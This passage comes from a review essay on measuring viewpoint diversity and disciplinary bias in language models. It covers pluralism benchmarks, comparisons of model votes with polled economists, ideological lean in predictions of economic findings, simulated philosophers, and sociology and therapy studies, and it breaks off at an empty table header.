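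The models scored higher than people on the measure corresponding to validity, which is the share of responses close to something a person had written. The models' scores were between 94 and 98 per cent, compared with 90 to 93 per cent for the second human sample. A higher score does not mean better responses, because people sometimes write things that nobody else thought of. Increasing the randomness of sampling raised the models' coverage but also produced more responses unlike any human one. If the same pattern holds for political opinions, a model with near-perfect validity may be producing only the most familiar views.

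### Counting distinct claims

Both approaches so far need a human reference, but *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measures how varied a model's claims are without one. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons and historical events in 12 countries, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. A language model then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and another program grouped two claims if each implied the other.

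Simply counting the groups would give a claim that appears once the same importance as one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues therefore use Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes five different claims about recruitment equally often, D is 5. If one claim accounts for 80 per cent and the other four for 5 per cent each, D is about 2.2, so the output is about as varied as an even split between two claims. The researchers also trimmed the samples to a similar estimated completeness, because a sample of the same size misses more rare claims when the source is more varied.

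For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on up to 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic. The pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, which was 18.7 per cent higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The gap has narrowed because newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Giving models web pages to draw on also raised their diversity considerably.

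These figures describe the variety many users would see between them, not the variety within one answer. The comparison with search assumes that people read far down the results, and someone who opens only the first page may find less variety than in a long answer from GPT-5. Distinct claims can also share a viewpoint. A model could make a hundred of them about coffee prices, wages and farm programmes in Colombia using only economics. False claims count too, because Wright and colleagues did not score accuracy. Their measure detects repetition well, but a high score is weak evidence that a model presents explanations from several disciplines.

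### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Coverage can only be measured against a chosen list of views. OvertonBench bases its list on what participants believe, and does not require a view to have the suggestive evidence or significant public support that Sorensen and colleagues ask for. On diversity programmes, for example, its algorithm found four viewpoints among about 60 people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of them and scored 0.25, although only one participant held that view, so one person's opinion counted as a quarter of the reasonable range. When viewpoints were weighted by how many people held them, the score fell to 0.017, or one in 60. Weighting fixes the problem, but it also means that an answer loses little of its score by ignoring a small minority with a good argument.

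Other researchers take their list of viewpoints from online discussions. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single opinions and check how many of these a model's answer includes. They found that answers cover fewer of the opinions when the user reveals a belief. A reviewer objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and that the method mostly gives rare and popular opinions the same weight. Mundada and colleagues replied that other sources could replace Reddit and agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

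Published research seems a safer basis than popularity for questions of cause and effect, but someone still has to choose which research to use. Kirsten and colleagues used Wikipedia lists and catalogues of known proofs, which they acknowledge are incomplete and may be biased. Even plain facts can depend on which authority one accepts. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from the database Wikidata and found that none of four models reliably acknowledged the dispute.

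The choice of reference group could decide how an answer about armed groups scores. In interviews by Gómez and colleagues, former Tamil Tigers often named coercion, while former Islamist radicals never did. An answer that discusses coercion would therefore score higher on coverage when measured against the Tamil Tigers' views, but lower on validity when measured against the radicals'. Economists, sociologists and military analysts would each supply a different list of views, but no study appears to have compared answers against lists from different disciplines. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed work published up to October 2026 and found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism. All four used a general population as the reference, rather than a particular country or a subgroup such as a profession.

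Since no single list is neutral, a sensible test would measure coverage separately for each reference group. A model that covers 80 per cent of economists' views and 30 per cent of sociologists' clearly leans towards economics, but a single combined score would not show this.

### Does half a sentence count?

Suppose Answer A spends four paragraphs on paid work and then adds that "some young men are also forced to join". A program that matches claims would probably count coercion as covered. A stricter reader might not count it unless the answer also explained who forces them, how common it is and what would protect them. Removing coercion from the list of views the answer contains would lower coverage from 60 to 40 per cent and validity from 75 to 67 per cent.

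OvertonBench asks the people who hold a view whether an answer represents it, and they seem to be demanding. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints, including support for stricter laws, which about 61 per cent of participants held. The seven answers probably mentioned the case for stricter laws, but too briefly or with too many qualifications for its supporters to feel mostly represented.

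That makes the ratings a better test of adequate treatment than a search for matching sentences, but they may also reflect raters' objections to how an answer treats the opposing view. For example, a supporter of gun control may give a low rating because the answer presents the opposing case as equally strong, although an Overton-pluralistic answer has to present that case. Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not determine how length and hedging affect whether people feel represented.

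The cut-off also adds some noise. A group whose average rating is 3.9 counts as not covered, and lowering the cut-off to as little as 3.6 changed the overall order of the models somewhat, though the top three stayed the same. Very small groups are also more likely to pass by luck. Most groups' averages were below 4, and one generous rating is enough to lift a group of one above the cut-off, while a group of 35 needs many.

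## Do models agree with economists, and with which ones?

Economists are the easiest experts to compare with language models, because the Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of prominent academic economists. Each member votes on a short proposition using a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", rates their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The centre publishes every vote under the economist's name.

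In *AI, Innovation and Society*, the Kent Clark Center asked the 50 members of its European panel whether an effective ban on chatbots like ChatGPT would measurably harm a country's innovation. Seven strongly agreed, twenty-four agreed, seven were uncertain, one disagreed, one had no opinion and ten did not answer.

Early comparisons between models and experts covered only ChatGPT. Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, asked ChatGPT questions from surveys of economists and found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave strong, one-sided opinions, while GPT-4o was closer to an average economist. Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024), in *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of almost 800 climate-policy researchers from many disciplines. ChatGPT's answers matched the majority view on eight of ten statements about carbon pricing,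 but it rated effectiveness, efficiency, equity and feasibility as all extremely important, which only 6.5 per cent of the researchers did.

In the largest comparison, *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 propositions from the Clark Center's archive to 15 models and compared the answers with 45,983 responses from 179 economists on the American, European and finance panels. The propositions date from November 2011 to January 2026, and the American panel answered most of them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek each supplied three models, and newer models have since replaced all 15.

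Gürdal and Torul began the prompt with "You are an expert academic economist" and asked for a vote, one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 10. Because this is a persona prompt, the results show how well models imitate economists on request, and their default answers might differ. Gürdal and Torul also used only one wording and a temperature of 0, at which the software always picks the most probable token, so each model gave one answer per proposition. The study therefore cannot show whether repeated answers would divide as the economists did.

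### Matching the most common vote

A model scores an exact match if it chooses the panel's most common vote. On the chatbot ban that vote is "agree", so a model that answered "strongly agree" would score only a near match. Exact matches ranged from 45.2 per cent of propositions for Grok 4.1 to 64.6 per cent for Gemini 3.0 Flash, with GPT-5.2 at 63.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 58.9. Individual economists chose their panel's most common vote 52.4 per cent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did so more often.

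A model that agreed with everything would probably do quite well too, since "agree" is the economists' most frequent vote. The near-match rates of 78 to 97 per cent are even easier to reach that way, because "agree" is within one step of three of the five possible votes. Correlations are more convincing, because a model that always gave the same answer would have no correlation with the economists' average vote. Gürdal and Torul found correlations that ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the models were clearly responding to what the propositions said.

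All 15 models matched economists less often on propositions about what governments or others should do than on others, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul identified these 134 propositions by keywords, which is a crude way to separate values from facts. Still, the result fits the idea that economists' training settles less about what is desirable than about cause and effect, so models have a less consistent pattern to imitate on questions about values.

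### The missing "strongly agree"

The clearest difference between models and economists is how strongly they agree. Gürdal and Torul compare the models' votes with all of the economists' responses, 17.9 per cent of which were abstentions. The models could not abstain, so economists who voted are the better comparison. Dividing each of the economists' shares by 0.821 excludes the abstentions and gives the third column.

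| Vote (per cent) | All economists | Economists who voted | Average of 15 models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 40.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 59.8 |
| Uncertain | 21.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 19.9 | 32.9 | 0.7 | 12.2 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 14.1 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 43.7 | 20.3 |
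| Strongly disagree | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| No vote | 17.9 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After the correction, models voted "agree" about one and a half times as often as economists, rather than almost twice as often. They voted "uncertain" only half as often, a wider gap than in the uncorrected figures. Counting "agree" and "strongly agree" together, models agreed with 60 per cent of propositions and economists with 57 per cent, but the models hardly ever agreed strongly.

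A missing vote is not necessarily a sign of doubt, so it probably should not be counted as "uncertain". In the poll on chatbots, ten of the eleven missing votes came from economists who did not respond at all.

Gürdal and Torul think post-training probably suppresses extreme answers. But a general tendency toward neutral answers should also have made "strongly disagree" rare, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 chose it more often than economists did. The study also didn't test base models, so it cannot show when in training the strong agreement disappeared.

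Averages also hide large differences between subjects. On health, education and welfare, the newest models answered "agree" 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent of all the economists' responses. This 32-point gap would still be about 23 points if economists abstained on these subjects at the usual rate. On international trade and macroeconomics, the models disagreed about twice as often as the economists.

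### Scoring the explanation instead of the vote

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the five fixed options hid how strongly a model's reasoning favoured one side. They therefore scored the short explanation that came with each vote, using a method called semantic similarity rating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote five reference statements for every proposition, giving the reasons of someone who strongly disagrees, someone who disagrees, and so on up the scale. A second program converted each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and measured how similar the model's explanation was to each reference statement. A formula then turned the five similarities into probabilities:

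πₖ = exp(sₖ / 0.01) / [exp(s₁ / 0.01) + … + exp(s₅ / 0.01)]

Here sₖ is the similarity to statement k and πₖ is the probability of that vote. The expected vote, which lies between 1 and 5, is the sum of each vote's position on the scale multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an explanation has similarities of 0.55, 0.57, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.61, in order from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The formula gives "agree" a probability of 66 per cent, "strongly agree" 24 per cent, "uncertain" 9 per cent and the other two less than 1 per cent combined. The expected vote is about 4.1. Because the formula divides similarities by 0.01, a lead of 0.01 makes a vote 2.7 times as probable.

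On average, the method gave "strongly agree" a probability of 22.3 per cent, but models chose it only 0.1 per cent of the time. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning expresses much more conviction than their votes.

Measurement error could produce the same result. The average probabilities were 14, 21, 19, 24 and 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent each that the method would give if it could barely tell the five positions apart. Arguments for and against the same proposition use many of the same words, so their embeddings may well be similar. For every model, the method's scores also agreed with economists less than the plain votes did, with exact matches of only 28 to 38 per cent. Real but unusual convictions could cause that too, but nobody appears to have checked the scores against human readings of the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the 15 models, so its way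 of arguing helped define the scale on which all of them were scored.

### When economists disagree

Gürdal and Torul examined why models matched economists less well after 2019. They measured error as the distance between a model's vote and economists' most common vote, averaged over the 15 models. The error rose by 0.43 points on the five-point scale for each extra point of standard deviation in the economists' votes, and by 0.08 points for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of economists who were uncertain. Once they accounted for these two factors, the yearly increase in error shrank by 74 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Newer propositions seem to be harder mainly because they divide economists more.

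Some of the fall in the match rate on divisive questions is built into the score. If economists split 40/35/25 over three options, a model that votes with the 35 per cent counts as wrong, but so would 60 per cent of the economists. Pairs of economists gave the same vote on 46.5 per cent of the least divisive third of propositions and 31.2 per cent of the most divisive third. The falling match rate is therefore weak evidence that models reason worse about divisive questions.

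Missing training data may also explain some errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.21 points on propositions published just after its training data ended, which suggests that it had partly relied on remembering earlier debates. Claude 3 Haiku's error did not jump. Only these two models were tested this way, and both are old.

On average, the models gave a confidence of 7.5 out of 10 and the economists 5.8. Some models' stated confidence was a better guide than others' to which questions divide economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most in response to disagreement, by about 2.5 points for each extra point of standard deviation in the economists' votes. Grok 4.1 lowered its confidence by only 0.7 points and almost never voted "uncertain", however divided the economists were.

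Gürdal and Torul also tested whether a model's confidence predicted a match on the most divisive third of propositions. Each extra point of confidence was associated with a match rate about 16 percentage points higher for Grok 4 and about 7 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confidence barely predicted a match for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, although Gemini's confidence averaged 8 out of 10. Readers who took high confidence from any of these models as a sign of consensus would often be wrong.

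Most of the models had a more accurate sense than the economists of how likely they were to match the panel. If a confidence of 7 is read as a 70 per cent chance of matching it, the average gap between confidence and results was 22 points for economists and 6 points for GPT-5.2, and 13 of the 15 models had a smaller gap than the economists. This comparison favours the models, because economists state how sure they are of their own answer, which has little to do with how many colleagues share it. In a Kent Clark Center poll on whether AI will speed up economic growth, Caroline Hoxby of Stanford wrote, "I am confident that this is uncertain." The most confident economists in the archive often held minority views, and all 15 models were less likely to match economists who reported high confidence.

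Someone who asks several models a question will hear much less disagreement than someone who asks the same number of economists. On average, two models gave the same vote 69.4 per cent of the time, and two economists did so 39.1 per cent of the time. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Part of the gap between models and economists arises because the models used fewer of the options. If votes were drawn at random in each group's overall proportions, two models would agree about 44 per cent of the time and two economists 28 per cent, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. The correlation between votes depends less on how many options are used, and it was also much higher among models (0.65) than among economists (0.37).

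### Which economists do models resemble?

American economists traditionally distinguish "freshwater" departments near the Great Lakes, which have a reputation for trusting markets, from "saltwater" departments near the coasts, which have a reputation for seeing more need for government. Gürdal and Torul counted Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater, and Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. For each proposition, they tested whether a model was more likely to match economists from either group than economists from elsewhere.

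Thirteen of the 15 models matched freshwater economists significantly more often than they matched economists outside both groups. Gürdal and Torul call this a freshwater bias, and it was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.8 percentage points. But Claude also matched saltwater economists 1.9 points more often than outsiders, and GPT-5.2 showed no difference between the two schools. Ten of the 15 models had a larger advantage for freshwater economists than for saltwater economists. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, ten or more would lean towards freshwater about 15 per cent of the time. A lopsided count is even more likely because the models resemble one another.

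An advantage this small could also come from how people use the scale. The models almost never voted "strongly agree", so they rarely matched an economist who did. A school whose members prefer the milder "agree" would therefore match the models more often, even if both schools held the same opinions.

Abstentions could have a similar effect. The analysis appears to include all 45,983 responses, even abstentions. If an abstention counts as a failure to match, economists who answer more polls will seem closer to the models. For example, if two economists each match the models on 50 per cent of their actual votes, one who answers 90 per cent of the polls would have an overall match rate of 45 per cent, and one who answers 80 per cent would have 40 per cent. That five-point difference is larger than any tilt in the study.

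The same doubts apply to the reported tilt towards prestige. Thirteen models matched Nobel laureates significantly more often than they matched other panel members, and the advantages across all the models ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 points. Gürdal and Torul infer that the most famous economists carry extra weight in training text. This is plausible, but the gap could also arise if laureates answer more polls or vote with the majority more often. Models also matched the American panel better than the European one, but only one of the 885 propositions went to both panels, so the two results come from almost entirely different questions.

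Gürdal and Torul's own analysis of the models' reasoning suggests the opposite. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate John Cochrane, a market-oriented economist at Hoover, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whom they treat as more favourable to government intervention. On the 346 propositions where the two imitations differed by at least two points on the scale, the explanations of 14 of the 15 models were closer to the Acemoglu imitation. GPT-4o's explanations were closer to the Acemoglu imitation on about 55 per cent of these propositions and to the Cochrane imitation on about 30 per cent.

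This result depends on the same doubtful embeddings and on Claude's account of each economist's views. Acemoglu sits on the Clark Center's American panel, so comparing the models with his actual votes would have been more informative. When Gürdal and Torul compared models with real panel members, the closest match for eight of the 15 models was Raj Chetty of Harvard. The study gives good evidence that models can imitate mainstream academic economists, but little evidence about which school of economics their answers follow.

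### Predicting what studies found

Researchers can also compare models with findings, which avoids the question of whose opinion to use. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers that later appeared in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding names a cause, an outcome and a setting, and records whether the effect was positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant. The correct answer is the one the paper's authors reported from their preferred analysis.

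Across 19 models and several versions of the task, accuracy was 78 per cent for positive effects and 64 per cent for negative ones, but only 19 per cent for effects that were not significant. This is a serious weakness on contested questions, because one side often believes there is no detectable effect. Three economists also tried ten questions for each task. Given only the setting, they predicted the effect less accurately than the models did, so the task is hard for specialists too, but the test was too small to establish whether models or economists are better at it.

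In a follow-up, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for findings on which people with different economic ideologies would expect different results. After a rise in the minimum wage, for example, someone with a market-oriented view would expect employers to hire fewer people because labour costs more. Someone with an intervention-oriented view would expect employment to hold up because workers have more to spend or find more suitable jobs. Four language models labelled each finding with the effect each side would expect, without seeing the actual result. The two labels differed for 1,056 findings. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94 per cent and the other 98 per cent.

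In 878 of the contested cases, the result matched one of the two expectations: the intervention-oriented view in 507 cases (57.7 per cent) and the market-oriented view in 371. Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, were 8.5 percentage points more accurate when the intervention-oriented view was right than when the market-oriented view was. For open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the gap was 14.2 points.

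Three models had a small gap in the opposite direction: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. But the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 12.8 points in favour of intervention. The average gap also varied by subject, from 1 point in trade to about 20 in health care.

### How much of the gap comes from the base rate?

The test contained more intervention-side findings (507) than market-side ones (371), which could contribute to the apparent bias towards government intervention in these gaps. A model that made 100 mistakes on each side would be right on about 80 per cent of the intervention-side findings and 73 per cent of the market-side ones, a 7-point gap due only to the difference in group size.

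The final column of the table applies this reasoning to the actual results by keeping each model's total number of mistakes but dividing them equally between the two sides.

| Models | Accuracy when intervention view is right (per cent) | Accuracy when market view is right (per cent) | Actual gap (points) | Gap if mistakes split equally (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models, average | 72.5 | 64.1 | +8.5 | +10 |
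| 7 open models, average | 66.1 | 51.9 | +14.2 | +13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | +9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6 | 55.8 | +12.8 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | +10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | +5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | +10 |

An equal split would explain the whole average gap for closed models and most of it for open ones. Lee and colleagues report that when models predicted one of the two expected results, they chose the intervention side 59.5 per cent of the time, close to its true share of 57.7 per cent. They also calculate how far mistakes lean towards intervention, as a share of all mistakes. The average is 2.3 per cent for closed models, or about six out of 273 mistakes, and 7.3 per cent for open ones.

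The models may still be biased. If their mistakes were unrelated to ideology, they would be equally accurate on both sides. They would then make more mistakes on the larger, intervention-oriented group, so their predictions would favour intervention less often than the real findings do. The models' actual predictions favour intervention more often than this standard implies. That could reflect ideology, but a forecaster who is unsure should lean towards the more common result, and the models may have learned from economics papers which results are more common. This test cannot separate the two explanations, because the more common results are also the ones that favour intervention.

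Whether the Claude exceptions, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, look neutral depends on the standard used. Both come close to equal accuracy, but more of their mistakes lean towards the market than towards intervention, by 6 and 10 per cent of all their mistakes respectively. When one side is right more often, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot have both equal accuracy and an equal number of mistakes in each direction.

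Lee and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. When they matched 352 findings from each side by subject and estimated difficulty, the average gap for all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. A clear gap also remained when they changed the wording of the prompt, and in a regression that also accounted for whether effects were positive or negative. These checks make it unlikely that harder questions explain the gap, but they cannot remove the effect of learned base rates, because a model that leans towards the more common answer will still do so on a balanced selection of its predictions. A better check would use subjects where most findings are market-oriented. If models leaned towards the market there, base rates would be the likely cause.

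The best evidence of a real lean comes from the Qwen models. Qwen 3-8B's gap is about twice what an equal split of mistakes would produce. The gap grew from 9.9 points in the base version to 20.3 points in the post-trained version, and the mistakes went from almost balanced to leaning towards intervention by 17 per cent. Qwen 3-14B changed in the same direction. Both versions of each model answered questions from the same set, so the base rate in the test cannot explain the change. Post-training seems to have increased the lean in these two models, but it may have affected others differently.

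### Why the two studies can disagree

Gürdal and Torul report that models lean towards market-oriented economists, while Lee and colleagues report that they lean towards intervention-oriented results. Both could be right, because the first study measures agreement with economists and the second measures errors in predicting findings. Suppose most Chicago economists are uncertain whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, while most Harvard economists strongly disagree that it would. A model that answers "uncertain" matches Chicago. The same model might wrongly predict that a particular increase raised employment when it reduced employment, which counts as an error towards intervention.

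Matching a model's answers to an economist's also doesn't show which way the model leans. A model could be more favourable to government than every economist on the panel and still match Chicago more often than Harvard, if Chicago's economists were closer to it or used the scale similarly. The freshwater label also describes where an economist works, and departments contain people who disagree with each other.

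The studies agree more on how models compare with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 appear in both, as do two variants of Grok 4.1. Claude has the largest freshwater advantage over saltwater and no intervention gap, GPT-5.2 has no freshwater advantage and a gap of 10.2 points, and Grok is in between on both measures. Three models would show this pattern by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that differences between models may be easier to establish than a lean shared by all of them.

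*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested what models treat as a good economic outcome, which neither of the studies above did, by having them rate policies with different predicted effects. In the first version of the experiment, a model acted as a minister or central banker and scored each policy from 0 to 100. The predictions varied seven outcomes, such as growth, unemployment, inflation and public debt, so a regression could estimate how much each one affected the score. In the revised results, most models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave more weight to high growth, low unemployment and low inequality than to low inflation and low debt.

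A model with these priorities could still predict every economic finding correctly, because the findings are about causes rather than values. The exact ranking also seems to depend on the experiment's design, since growth mattered least in the first version. Chupilkin judges the models' priorities to be left-leaning in general, but no economists rated the same policies, so the experiment cannot show whether the models are to the left of the profession.

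## Do models reproduce how sociologists, psychologists and philosophers differ?

Researchers have had to use one-off surveys, journal articles and therapy transcripts for fields without a regular panel like the economists'. The closest test of a gap between two disciplines looks at physics and philosophy of science rather than two social sciences.

### Physicists and philosophers of science

Scientific realism is the view that successful science describes the world as it is, including things nobody can perceive directly, such as electrons. Instrumentalists think theories are only tools for classifying and predicting what people observe. A survey published in 2024 asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate their agreement with 30 statements about this dispute from 0 to 100. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT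 model, rate the same statements once in the role of each of the 535 people.

The model's average rating of a statement typically differed from the physicists' average by 8.4 points and from the philosophers' by 8.9. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also calculated a realism score, which is higher for respondents who agree more with 14 realist statements and less with 8 instrumentalist ones. Real physicists scored 4.3 points higher than real philosophers. The model's simulated physicists also scored higher than its simulated philosophers, but by only 2.3 points.

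Errors of this size matter because the fields' scores are so close together. The simulated physicists scored 7.7 points below the real ones, which puts them about 3 points below the real philosophers. Anyone who relied on the model for physicists' views would have concluded that physicists are more sceptical of realism than philosophers actually are.

The prompts also gave different information about the two groups. A physicist's prompt gave the person's subfield, experience and type of work, while a philosopher's prompt gave the person's position in the debate, such as structural realism. The 2.3-point gap therefore reflects what the model had learned about those positions as well as about the two disciplines. Prompts that gave only a job title would better isolate the effect of discipline.

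Individual answers also varied less in the simulation. The standard deviation of people's ratings was on average 14.7 points larger than the model's for physicists and 12.2 points larger for philosophers. People's ratings often spread across the whole scale or gathered at one end, but the model's ratings formed a bell shape around their average.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found that the simulated people were more coherent than the real ones and suggested, half seriously, that machines may be better philosophers. Their coherence score measures how little someone's ratings vary across the realist and instrumentalist statements, counting agreement with instrumentalism as disagreement with realism. A person who answered 50 to everything would get the highest possible score without taking any position. The model's apparent coherence may just be another result of its avoiding the ends of the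 scale.

GPT-3.5-turbo is old, but newer models did no better when Pizzochero and Dellaferrera repeated the test for physicists. The average error was 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025. The researchers did not repeat the test for philosophers, and nobody else appears to have measured the gap between the two fields again.

### Disagreement among philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested newer models on disagreement within philosophy. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the profiles of 277 professional philosophers. Each profile listed the person's specialisms and interests, and where and when they earned their PhD. The models then predicted each person's position on 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of the profession.

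With positions scaled from 0 to 1, the variance of answers to a question averaged 0.062 for the philosophers, 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.026 for GPT-5.1. Across all the models, the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times the model's. Because variance uses squared distances, the philosophers' answers were typically about 1.2 to 1.5 times as far from their average.

Some of this shortfall comes from the test itself. The profiles did not state anyone's views, and the models ran at a temperature of 0, so each model gave only its best guess for each person. This narrows the spread, as it did in the life satisfaction predictions. The philosophers had also answered only 19 per cent of the questions, compared with 36 to 70 per cent for the models, so the two variances describe different mixtures of people.

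Shi and Haupt found that, in the models' answers, specialists in the same area of philosophy tended to share positions even where neither the 277 philosophers nor the full survey of 1,785 showed this pattern. For example, a model might put nearly all ethicists on one side of a question that divides real ethicists. The models also overstated the correlations between answers to different questions.

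Extra training solved only part of the problem. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on philosophers' real answers to an earlier survey. The connections between the model's answers became more realistic, but the variance in its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, further below the human figure.

A model can understate the difference between two fields' average opinions and still make the fields look clearly opposed. If that difference and the spread of opinion within each field both halve, a person's field predicts their opinion just as well as before.

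### Rival schools of sociology

Sociologists disagree about what counts as good research. Positivists look for regularities in social life that they can measure objectively, while interpretivists hold that no neutral standpoint exists and study how people create meaning in everyday situations. Each approach is a paradigm, a set of shared beliefs about what to study and how. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) tested whether a model can judge research as a follower of one paradigm or its rival.

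They asked ChatGPT 5 to name pairs of sociological paradigms whose followers consider each other's work worthless. It listed eight pairs, described them and wrote database searches to find articles for each. GPT-4o mini then scored 1,490 articles from one to four stars, based on their titles and abstracts and on the guidelines for Britain's national research assessment. It scored every article in five roles:

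- a neutral assessor
- a follower of the article's paradigm
- a follower of the article's paradigm who opposes the rival one
- a follower of the rival paradigm
- a follower of the rival paradigm who opposes the article's own

Articles scored highest with a follower of their own paradigm, but only slightly higher than with the neutral assessor. Opposition had a larger effect. For 14 of the 16 paradigms, articles scored lowest on average with a follower of the rival paradigm who opposed their own. Thelwall and colleagues show the averages only in charts, but they describe the opponents' penalty as substantial in some cases.

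Letting ChatGPT choose the pairs of paradigms was a weakness, because sociologists might not recognise all of them as real rivals. Thelwall and colleagues defend the choice as a way to ensure that the model understood the paradigms, but a different model scored the articles. The searches were also inaccurate. When Thelwall classified 200 of the articles without seeing their labels, only 66 per cent fitted the intended paradigm and almost a quarter fitted its rival.

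The researchers therefore ran a second study with five pairs of rival paradigms that they had checked themselves. It used 3,940 articles, about 87 per cent of which fitted their paradigm. The prompts now described a belief without naming the paradigm and asked the model to "attach less value" to the other belief rather than oppose it. For seven of the ten paradigms, articles still got their lowest average score when the model took the role that favoured the rival belief and valued their own less. The biggest penalty was for interpretivist articles when the model scored them as a positivist. But the model did not mark down Marxist or materialist feminist work when its role emphasised culture.

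GPT-4o mini can favour one paradigm when a prompt tells it to, but no sociologists scored the same articles, so nobody knows whether real positivists are as harsh. With the neutral prompt, which is closest to a default answer, the model scored both paradigms similarly in most pairs. This is some evidence that it has no built-in favourite, although it gives most articles three stars, which could hide a mild preference. Readers would struggle to spot a bias in the model's written comments. Thelwall and colleagues found no comment that justified a low score by saying the article did not fit the paradigm.

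### Society or the individual?

A larger divide separates explanations that start with society from those that start with the person. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) follows the philosopher Sally Haslanger in distinguishing three ways to explain a social pattern such as women's economic disadvantage. A biological explanation cites innate differences, an individualistic one cites women's own choices, and a structural one cites the institutions, norms and power relations that limit those choices. In the paper's simpler example, a teacher grades students against one another, so a student's A depends on the grading system and her classmates as well as on her own work.

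No published study appears to have compared models' answers with those of surveyed sociologists or psychologists. Sociologists are known for structural explanations, while many psychologists study individual traits and thinking. A useful study would measure how often models give each kind of explanation when asked about poverty, crime or inequality, and compare that mix with each field's.

The closest research treats the choice of explanation as political. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines how further training on apparently harmless data can shift a model's ideology. Its list of ideological traits includes an emphasis on structural explanations of inequality, support for regulation, and doubt that market outcomes reflect merit.

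A score based on such a list cannot separate political views from disciplinary ones. If a model attributes poverty to discrimination and housing policy, its answer may reflect left-wing commentary, sociological research or both. To tell them apart, researchers would need to put the same questions to sociologists and psychologists with a range of political views. They would also need the models' default answers, not just their answers when told to respond as a sociologist.

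### How models conduct therapy

For psychology, the available evidence is more about practice than opinion. Schools of therapy differ in what the therapist does. Cognitive behavioural therapists help clients test unhelpful thoughts and practise new skills. Psychodynamic therapists interpret patterns that clients may not be aware of, and person-centred therapists mostly listen and reflect back what they hear.

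In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the digital health company Sword Health, compared clinicians with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. The researchers sorted what therapists say into ten "moves", such as asking questions, interpreting and teaching a skill. Each model read the transcript of a real session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. The models also led 40 sessions with a simulated client. Another language model labelled the moves, and it agreed with five licensed psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another. The table gives the share of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

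| Move (per cent of turns) | Clinicians | Models continuing clinicians' sessions | Models leading their own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
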